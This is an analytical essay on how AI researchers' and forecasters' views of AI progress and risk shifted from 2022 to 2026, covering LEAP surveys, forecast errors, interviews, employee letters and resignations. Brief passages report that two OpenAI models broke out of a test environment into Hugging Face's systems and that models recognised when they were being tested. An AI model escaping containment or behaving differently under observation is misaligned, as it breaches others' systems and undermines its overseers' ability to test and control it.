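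In the 2022 persuasion tournament, four months of debate did not materially change the views of superforecasters or experts. Their main disagreement was about catastrophe, while the Richter question is about impact of any kind, good or bad. People may come to expect a larger impact without becoming more afraid, so the answers to the Richter question don't show that new models changed the views that debate had not.

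### When the panel expects AGI

In the same 2026 survey, LEAP asked panelists how likely it is that over half of the panel will accept, before 2100, that AGI exists, and in which year they would expect this if it happens. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must exceed that employee's 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

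The median expert gave an 80% probability that it will happen. Assuming it does, the median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their middle year was 2047 rather than 2050.

The year 2050 is often easy to misread as the date by which experts see an even chance of AGI. It applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2058, assuming an even spread between 2050 and 2065. (This treats the medians as one person's answers, which is only approximately right.)

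The definition also differs from that of HLMI. It leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but it requires the AI to beat strong professionals and most panelists to agree that it has. Someone who expects such a system in 2040, and expects colleagues to take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. LEAP first asked this question in 2026, so the answers can't yet show whether the panel's AGI timelines have shortened.

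### A predicted vote reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey had used panel opinion in a more confusing way. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take roughly eight hours. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow. Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

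Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is different from a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. A panelist who is certain that 23% of members will choose "rapid" answers 23%, even though they think "rapid" has almost no chance of winning the vote.

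The two numbers can also differ in the other direction. Suppose a panelist sees a 40% chance of obviously rapid progress, in which case 90% of the panel would choose "rapid", and a 60% chance of slower progress, in which case 5% would. The average predicted share is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 5 = 39%, close to the panelist's 40% probability of rapid progress. But the most likely share is 5%, and a panelist could reasonably give that answer.

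Connacher Murphy, replying to Bouchard, defended the format because it lets the Forecasting Research Institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. Murphy initially also defended calling the results probabilities, as long as the report made clear that they were about the best-matching scenario. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the wording. The report now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute's launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, has the same correction.

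Bouchard's other criticism was that the slow scenario already includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, so it may have led panelists to treat considerable progress as the minimum. Murphy replied that people could choose the slow scenario as the best match even if they expected less, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached it. The criticism remains unresolved, because only a second version of the question, with a lower starting point, would show how much the scenarios influenced the answers. The 2026 AGI question avoids the first problem, because panelists directly estimate the probability of a majority.

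### Forecasts that events overtook

The panel has mostly underestimated how fast models improve. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

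A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test then had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. With a sample that small, the true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three different problems, so AI as a whole had improved less than the best single score suggests. Even so, the forecast was far too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

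Another question was about METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks. It fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The stricter 80% horizon is the length at which P(t) is 0.8, which is a quarter of h if b is 1. A three-hour horizon means the model can do tasks that take a person three hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

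When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

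Extending the 2025 trend would have given a more accurate forecast than the median expert's. Task lengths had been doubling about every 170 days in 2025. At that rate, starting from 20 April, they would reach about 4.2 hours by the end of December, so the median expert was predicting a slowdown. Experts also gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. If the 2025 trend continues from the Mythos result, it reaches eight hours sooner, around the end of 2026.

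Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days. According to Todd, the best score was 94% by September 2026. The median expert had also given a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems chosen in 2000. People had already solved one, and Todd writes that AI seems to have solved another in September 2026. Conference authors had been further off, with a median estimate of about 2054 in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey.

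Panelists did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees there has been none. Superforecasters underestimated AI companies' sales. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

### Whether being wrong led panelists to revise

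Experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact after progress beat their expectations, as people who learn from their mistakes would. The best test of whether the errors caused the revisions would compare individuals. If they did, the people who most underestimated the coding and mathematics scores should have raised their expected Richter level most. LEAP collects both kinds of answer from the same people, but the institute has so far compared only group averages.

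Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, yet the superforecasters' Richter mean rose by 0.39 and the public's by only 0.07. Being wrong was therefore not enough to make people revise their views. Many members of the public may not have noticed that AI had improved on a programming test faster than they expected, or may have seen no connection between that and society in 2040.

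Even experts who noticed the failed forecasts could have had good reasons to change their views little. Those forecasts were mostly about tests, while the Richter question is about effects on society. Someone who thinks adoption is the main obstacle learns little from a high score in mathematics, and the economic figures had not surprised them. The panel also seems to have been slow to learn to follow trends. Four months after the coding forecast failed, the panel's median prediction for METR's horizon was again below what the existing rate of progress implied.

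Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, describes changing methods after making such errors. Todd had placed early forecasts about halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and had thought too little about how scores grow. On some tests, doubling from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as doubling from 10% to 20%. Todd writes that forecasts made after correcting both mistakes were more accurate. For the METR horizon, Todd predicted six hours by the end of 2026 when the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. This is Todd's own account, but it includes the earlier forecasts, so others can check it.

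### Early and late timelines did equally well

A separate survey tested whether people who expect human-level AI soon are better at predicting the next year. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed them. The 421 participants came mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. They were much more concerned than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, and expected HLMI much sooner.

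| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
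| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the tests were mostly close, though even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that, taken naively, this accuracy would suggest the world is on track for HLMI in 2030, the forecasters' median date. The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years.

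But people with early timelines were not more accurate on the tests. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 across the five tests, and those who expected it later had +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny and could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The first group predicted faster progress, but the result fell between the two groups' forecasts often enough that neither group was clearly more accurate.

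Two people can also agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree mainly about whether good test results mean that AI can replace people in real work. Forecasting test scores accurately for a year gives neither of them a reason to change position. Forecasts of what happens when companies let AI do whole research projects would be more useful, because the two views predict different results there.

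A new model can change forecasts for a particular test far more easily than views of the world in 2040. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterwards. Different people answered before and after, and the organisers later updated the reference scores on the form, so some participants may only have adjusted to the new starting number. Still, the jump of about 40 points is much larger than any change in the Richter answers over nine months.

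### The risk survey of mid-2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about major risks from AI in May and June 2026. In the resulting report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2035. They most often had in mind cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

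They considered a global catastrophe much less likely. The question defined this as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave one answer assuming AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' answers with no assumption about AI progress.

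| Median expert probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk is about five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times higher for 2030. A panelist who comes to expect faster progress can therefore become more worried without changing their view of how dangerous a given kind of AI is. If someone with these estimates moves 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress, their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 rises by 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 percentage points. The AI Impacts question about long-run effects does not capture this kind of change.

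Panelists also seem to treat companies' actions as evidence. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release, and some forecasters took this as a sign that models had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The forecasters who cited Mythos had mostly not used it themselves and were reacting to Anthropic's judgement of it, which is closer to social influence than to direct exposure.

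LEAP has asked about catastrophe only once, so its surveys cannot show whether the events of 2025 and 2026 changed the panel's view of the danger. The next survey, in June and July, asked about benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecasts an American life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The same experts expect rapid progress to bring large gains in health and also see a 10% chance that it leads to catastrophe, so a rise in someone's Richter level could reflect either hope or fear.

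### Little difference between groups of experts

The four groups of experts hardly disagreed in the first three surveys, which suggests that employers and professions did not strongly influence forecasts. The organisers compared pairs of groups 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues call the differences small. Individual experts, however, disagreed widely. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. Disagreement between people accounts for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, and the broad field someone works in explains very little of that disagreement. The rest of the variation comes from each person's own uncertainty.

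This is evidence against the common view that economists are sceptical and technologists are excited, but it is weak evidence about the views of staff at frontier companies. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the rest worked for companies with less access to unreleased models. A comparison of those 20 with the 76 computer scientists would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Staff who held extreme views, or whose employers discouraged outside surveys, may also have declined to join.

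The organisers sort experts by the employer each person named when they joined. If the organisers keep that information up to date, they could use later rounds to compare members who move to a frontier company with similar members who do not.

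## 2023 to October 2026: company employees, university researchers and people who resigned

LEAP found hardly any difference between groups of experts, but only 20 of its members worked for the largest AI companies. Interviews in 2025 suggest that researchers at such companies see the next few years quite differently from researchers at universities. The gap could come from employer incentives, selection, access to unreleased models or the influence of colleagues. People who resigned or criticised their employer provide some evidence about which explanation is right.

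### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits. The interviews were about whether AI will automate AI research, and whether that would cause explosive growth, the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good expected.

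Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that transform a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so. All of the company researchers said that their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, while academics often said they had given it little thought.

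The groups agreed more about danger. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics did. Opinions about explosive growth also overlapped. Sixteen interviewees expressed some technical doubt about it, including at least two current or former frontier staff, since only 14 interviewees were neither. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and even the doubtful PhD student expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

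The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found 10 of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from MATS, the AI safety fellowship programme that funded the study. They found the other 15 through papers and workshops on related subjects, so the academics had probably thought about automated research more than most of their colleagues. Chance could also produce a noticeable gap between groups this small. For example, if six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

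### How the predictions had fared by August 2026

A year later, Field (2026) wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that AI had passed some of the milestones interviewees had suggested. Field's examples are top scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, workshop papers by an "AI Scientist" from the company Sakana, and a system by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that repeatedly modifies and retrains a model by itself. The first two only weakly support the predictions, because the Olympiad results came out in July 2025, before the interviews, and Sakana had announced its first peer-reviewed workshop paper that spring. One interviewee mentioned the Olympiad results.

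The interviewees' expectation of secrecy has proved more accurate. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected that if a model could speed up AI research, companies would keep it internal, and only four expected companies to release it publicly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one was a research prototype OpenAI had never intended to release. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a very capable model, that September.

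Researchers still disagree mainly about whether improvements will compound. One company researcher said in 2025 that AI might be five doublings away from completing 40-hour tasks. At the four months per doubling the researcher assumed, that would take 20 months, until around spring 2027. Some events since then favour the company researchers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had created an "automated research intern", and announced two days later that an unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof is evidence against the view that language models cannot do original work. It is weaker evidence that they can choose research directions, because people can check a proof much more easily than they can judge a new idea.

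### Surveys made up mostly of academics

A team at University College London (UCL) had surveyed far more people in June and July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the analysed responses came from 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited.

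They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Only 3% wrote about existential risk, and another 4% about alignment or control. This is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys, in which the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. Someone can believe that and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

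The differences between sectors were small.

| Answer | Companies | Universities and research organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% |
| Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Most worried about the environment | 0% | 2% |
| AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work | 43% | 47% |

Company researchers were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI. Their greater concern about hype is surprising because they have a financial interest in the technology, but the survey grouped all companies together, and most of them do not train frontier models. Researchers' worries were more closely related to their opinions on AGI than to their sector. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who disagreed, the shares were 1% and 10%.

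O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people closest to the technology are less certain about it than people further away. The idea comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that certainty is highest among people one step removed from the research. The survey shows that researchers disagree with one another, but it provides little direct support for the conclusion because O'Donovan and colleagues do not compare how certain people at different distances were. They could have compared the 75% of respondents who said their job mostly involved AI with the 20% who said it somewhat did. The public are further from the technology than researchers, but were less positive about it. In a British survey, 36% of the public saw no way for AI to have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of the researchers.

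The 2025 interviews seem to contradict the claim, because the people closest to the newest models were the most convinced of rapid progress. But neither study separates understanding how models work from having used the newest ones. A university researcher who studies why models fail may understand them well without having seen the latest one, which an engineer at a frontier company may have used for months.

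For the third study, AAAI, the scientific society whose 2009 panel had doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Seventy percent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms exist, although 82% wanted any privately developed AGI to be under public control.

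Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in corporate research, so people often cite the 76% as the academic view. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76% may come from well under 475 answers. AAAI (2025) reports that 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other physical AI. A similar range for the AGI questions would mean about 150 to 260 people. The question was also about whether existing methods are enough, not when AGI will arrive, so someone who expects a new method next year could doubt scaling and still have a short timeline. The results have no breakdown by employer, and both surveys predate the most impressive models, so they cannot confirm the gap found in the interviews.

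### Incentives and selection

Sceptical interviewees told Field and colleagues that frontier companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. But the interviews were anonymous, so company researchers had little to gain by repeating a sales message. Many also described automated research as a serious risk, which is unlikely to help sell a product. Company researchers could still have persuaded themselves, as Schwardmann and colleagues found debaters did.

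Commercial incentives alone may not produce a belief in explosive growth. Chinese AI companies also need investors and customers, but a professor from China told the interviewers that these companies are focused on applications and "just want to use AI to make some money". This is one person's impression, and it fits poorly with the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers educated in China expected HLMI decades earlier than those educated in the United States. Both could be right if Chinese researchers expect human-level AI but do not expect it to improve itself explosively.

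Company researchers also said that "deep believers" leave universities to join frontier companies. If this selection were the whole explanation, people would arrive with their beliefs and keep them after leaving. Current employees in the study mostly saw the path as clear, but the four former employees disagreed about how clear it is. People who lose confidence may be more likely to leave, or people may lose confidence after they leave. We can't tell which from four former employees, each interviewed only once.

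### Unreleased models and daily conversation

A former frontier employee thought the main cause of the gap was "having first-person experience of how fast things have gone". This person said that people inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years ago, and which objections turned out to be false. But most of that history is public, and an academic who used each model on its release day would have seen nearly the same progress, only later.

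Insiders see models before outsiders do, and the length of that delay roughly limits how much private information can explain the difference between their forecasts. OpenAI worked on GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If other models have a similar delay, and the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, insiders have seen models that can do tasks about 2.8 times as long as released models can (2^1.5). Outsiders can allow for this by assuming that the trend will continue, so a six-month head start should move a forecast by about six months, unless insiders learn something that released models do not show, such as how much AI is speeding up their own research. Staff do have that information, but it would have to be very striking to justify a difference of many years.

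The idea that colleagues influence each other's beliefs through daily contact fits the interviews well. Staff said that leaders raised the subject of AI improving itself and encouraged them to think about it, and interviewees generally reported that their colleagues shared their views. One frontier researcher said that people discuss these questions at work "even if people in the labs are not believers in AGI". Regular discussion could spread good evidence or a shared mistake. People may also discuss the subject more because they already find it important. The interviews show that the two groups hear very different things at work, so social influence could maintain the gap even if something else created it.

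### The interests of academics and safety organisations

Universities also reward some views. A professor told the interviewers that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought an academic group could lose its funding for raising it. AAAI says that academics are generally averse to speculating about the future, but that a good number of leading researchers have recently broken with this.

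Researchers may also have a professional stake in language models being limited. In the AAAI survey, 62% of those who answered the relevant question thought human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. AAAI has represented that tradition since long before language models existed, and many of its members built their careers on it. If bigger neural networks are enough to reach human-level reasoning, much of their expertise loses value. Academics also cannot afford to train the largest models, which gives them a reason to hope progress will come from other approaches.

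Safety organisations have the opposite interest, because donors would have less reason to support them if extinction were very unlikely. David Krueger, one of the three researchers behind the interview study, founded a non-profit called Evitable and publicly warns about AI that improves itself. The interviews still count as evidence, but it would be better to also have the same study from researchers with no stake in the answer. Academics, company engineers and safety researchers can all be sincere and still work in places where one conclusion is more comfortable than the others.

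### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. Until then, former employees' silence was very weak evidence of what they believed.

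Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Kokotajlo expected to lose shares worth about 85% of the family's net worth as a result, so the decision is hard to explain by financial self-interest. A year later, Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. Kokotajlo therefore still expected AGI soon after giving up the OpenAI salary and daily contact with colleagues there. It is less clear whether this belief was independent of Kokotajlo's work and colleagues in general, because Kokotajlo then led an organisation known for short timelines and worked with people who shared them.

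In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI's dangers range from entrenched inequality to human extinction, and that confidentiality agreements stop staff from raising concerns. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar staff from criticising them, set up an anonymous way to report risks, and not punish people who go public when other channels fail. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, while five of the seven who had left gave their names. The sample is small, but it suggests that working at the company affected what people were willing to say in public, even when they held the same opinion.

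### The employee statement of July 2026

Two years later, a much larger group of 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" this progress.

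The jump from 13 signatories to 1,171 greatly overstates how much attitudes changed. The 2024 group asked companies to accept criticism from their own staff. The 2026 group asked a government to prepare for a possible slowdown. Field reports that OpenAI and Anthropic formally endorsed the 2026 request, so their employees who signed were agreeing with their employers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The total also doesn't measure what share of staff agreed, because nobody has published how many people the organisers asked or how many refused.

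The personal comments are more informative, because people gave different reasons for signing. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that after three years of evaluating AI capabilities, "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, described being surprised every few months despite repeatedly updating her predictions. Both comments suggest that direct exposure changed their beliefs. John Schulman, chief scientist at the company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Someone whose beliefs have not changed could still speak publicly for this reason.

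### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons online. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that he was leaving the industry (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

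Coxon's case is a better test of financial incentives than most, because he left Anthropic after four months and employees own none of their shares until they have stayed for six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might rise if investors concluded that AI was extremely powerful. But he was attacking OpenAI too, and restrictions on frontier companies would hurt its value. Other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after many years, when they had presumably already received their shares. Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and wealthy when he left Google in 2023.

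Coxon may also have wanted attention. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, but he could hardly have counted on this. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that many people had said similar things without such a reaction. According to Harici, Mrinank Sharma, a member of Anthropic's safety team, had resigned earlier that year with a warning that the world was in danger.

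Coxon's criticism was narrower than the headlines suggested. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and was not currently cutting corners. He feared that competition would eventually force even a careful company to do so. He also told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped staff justify pushing ahead. This is first-hand evidence of a group belief that suits an employer. If rivals are reckless, working for the more careful company seems like the responsible choice, so staff keep doing the work.

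Coxon's resignation is fairly strong evidence that he was sincere, but it is weak evidence about what convinced him and does not establish when he became worried. He has no well-known forecast from before he joined OpenAI, so he may have changed his mind there, or he may always have seen the danger and only recently decided that it was wrong to help. His reasons include things he had seen at work, such as models recognising that someone was testing them, and a judgement about competition that requires no access to secret models.

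### Estimates from inside and outside the companies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and said he personally put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) collected other people's estimates. In October, Geoffrey Irving published a much higher estimate in TIME.

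| Person | Position | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | AI doom |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10% to 20% | AI doom |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome |
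| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist of Resolution, formerly at the UK AI Security Institute | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than people |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director of the Center for AI Safety | More than 80% | AI doom |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety scientist | 99.99% | AI doom |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. Unlike most of the others, Hubinger's estimate has a deadline. Shendruk, who objects to false precision, gives that deadline as 2030, but Hubinger wrote "within the next decade".

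Allowing for that, the highest estimates come from people who do not work for frontier companies. This is evidence against the idea that company pay leads people to give high estimates, but the pattern could also arise because people who think building advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone are unlikely to take jobs building it. The people in the table were also chosen because they are famous for their opinions, so their estimates don't show what a typical employee or academic believes. Among LEAP's experts, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 2%.

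Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, describes almost ten years of working on AI's direction and dangers, first at OpenAI, then at DeepMind and then at the British government's institute for testing AI. The 50% estimate is therefore hard to attribute to loyalty to any one company, and Irving wants a pause that would hurt all of them. But Irving did much the same kind of work throughout, with many of the same professional contacts. People who spend their careers on the dangers of AI see the best evidence for concern, but they also spend time with the people who are most concerned.

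Irving uses 50% to convey that basic questions about AI safety remain open, and does not claim that the number is precise. But ignorance alone doesn't lead to 50%. If someone gives each of three independent failures a 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 12.5% when it requires all three and 87.5% when any one is enough. The estimate depends on how a person divides up the problem, which may be one reason why well-informed people give such different numbers.

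### Marketing, ideology or sincere belief

Many critics think that warnings of extinction serve the AI companies. Shendruk calls an estimate of the probability of extinction "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by the speaker's reputation rather than data, and argues that it distracts from the people AI is harming today. Hinton partly agrees, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. But a rough guess can be sincere, and people who are confident that the risk is close to zero have no reliable method either.

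The charge that companies' warnings are marketing is stronger when it is based on what the companies do. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. If his account is accurate, OpenAI's public concern has not led it to accept rules that would restrict it now. The July statement is open to the same suspicion, because it calls for tools to slow down later and commits nobody to slowing down today. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, replied in Axios that the lack of a policy was "the big issue" and that OpenAI was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including public reports of serious incidents.

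Marketing does not explain several of the individual statements well. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, but its head of alignment science said the company had no plan for the most important safety problem. Coxon gave up his shares and asked colleagues to reconsider their jobs. Irving called for a pause. AAAI, which is not an ally of the companies, also wonders whether they "really benefit from a narrative that their technology will end humanity". Who benefits from a statement is weak evidence of whether the speaker believes it. A company can profit even when its employees are sincere, because customers and investors may hear mainly that the product is powerful.

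Group ideology is a harder explanation to dismiss. Michael I. Jordan's view that young staff around San Francisco pick up their fear from one another fits Coxon's age and workplace, and it fits what the interviewees said about regular discussions at work. Hubinger and Irving both come from the small field of alignment research, as does Paul Christiano, who also backed Coxon's warning. People in this field already thought advanced AI could be catastrophic when language models could barely write a paragraph, so their concern can't have originated from access to the newest models. Their statements should count as one body of opinion with some variation, not as several independent findings.

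The charge fits Coxon less well, since he worked on making models more capable and had not joined as a safety researcher. The same is true of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". An ideology can spread beyond the group that started it, but by then OpenAI had also seen its own models break into another company's systems, which is a good reason for concern whatever one's colleagues believe.

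### Changing one's mind and deciding to speak

According to Twin Cities PBS, Coxon wrote in his post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, and added, "I hear the same people express fear privately". If he is right, some of the apparent alarm of 2026 is old belief that became public. Hubinger's reply supports him, because "we really do earnestly believe" describes an existing opinion.

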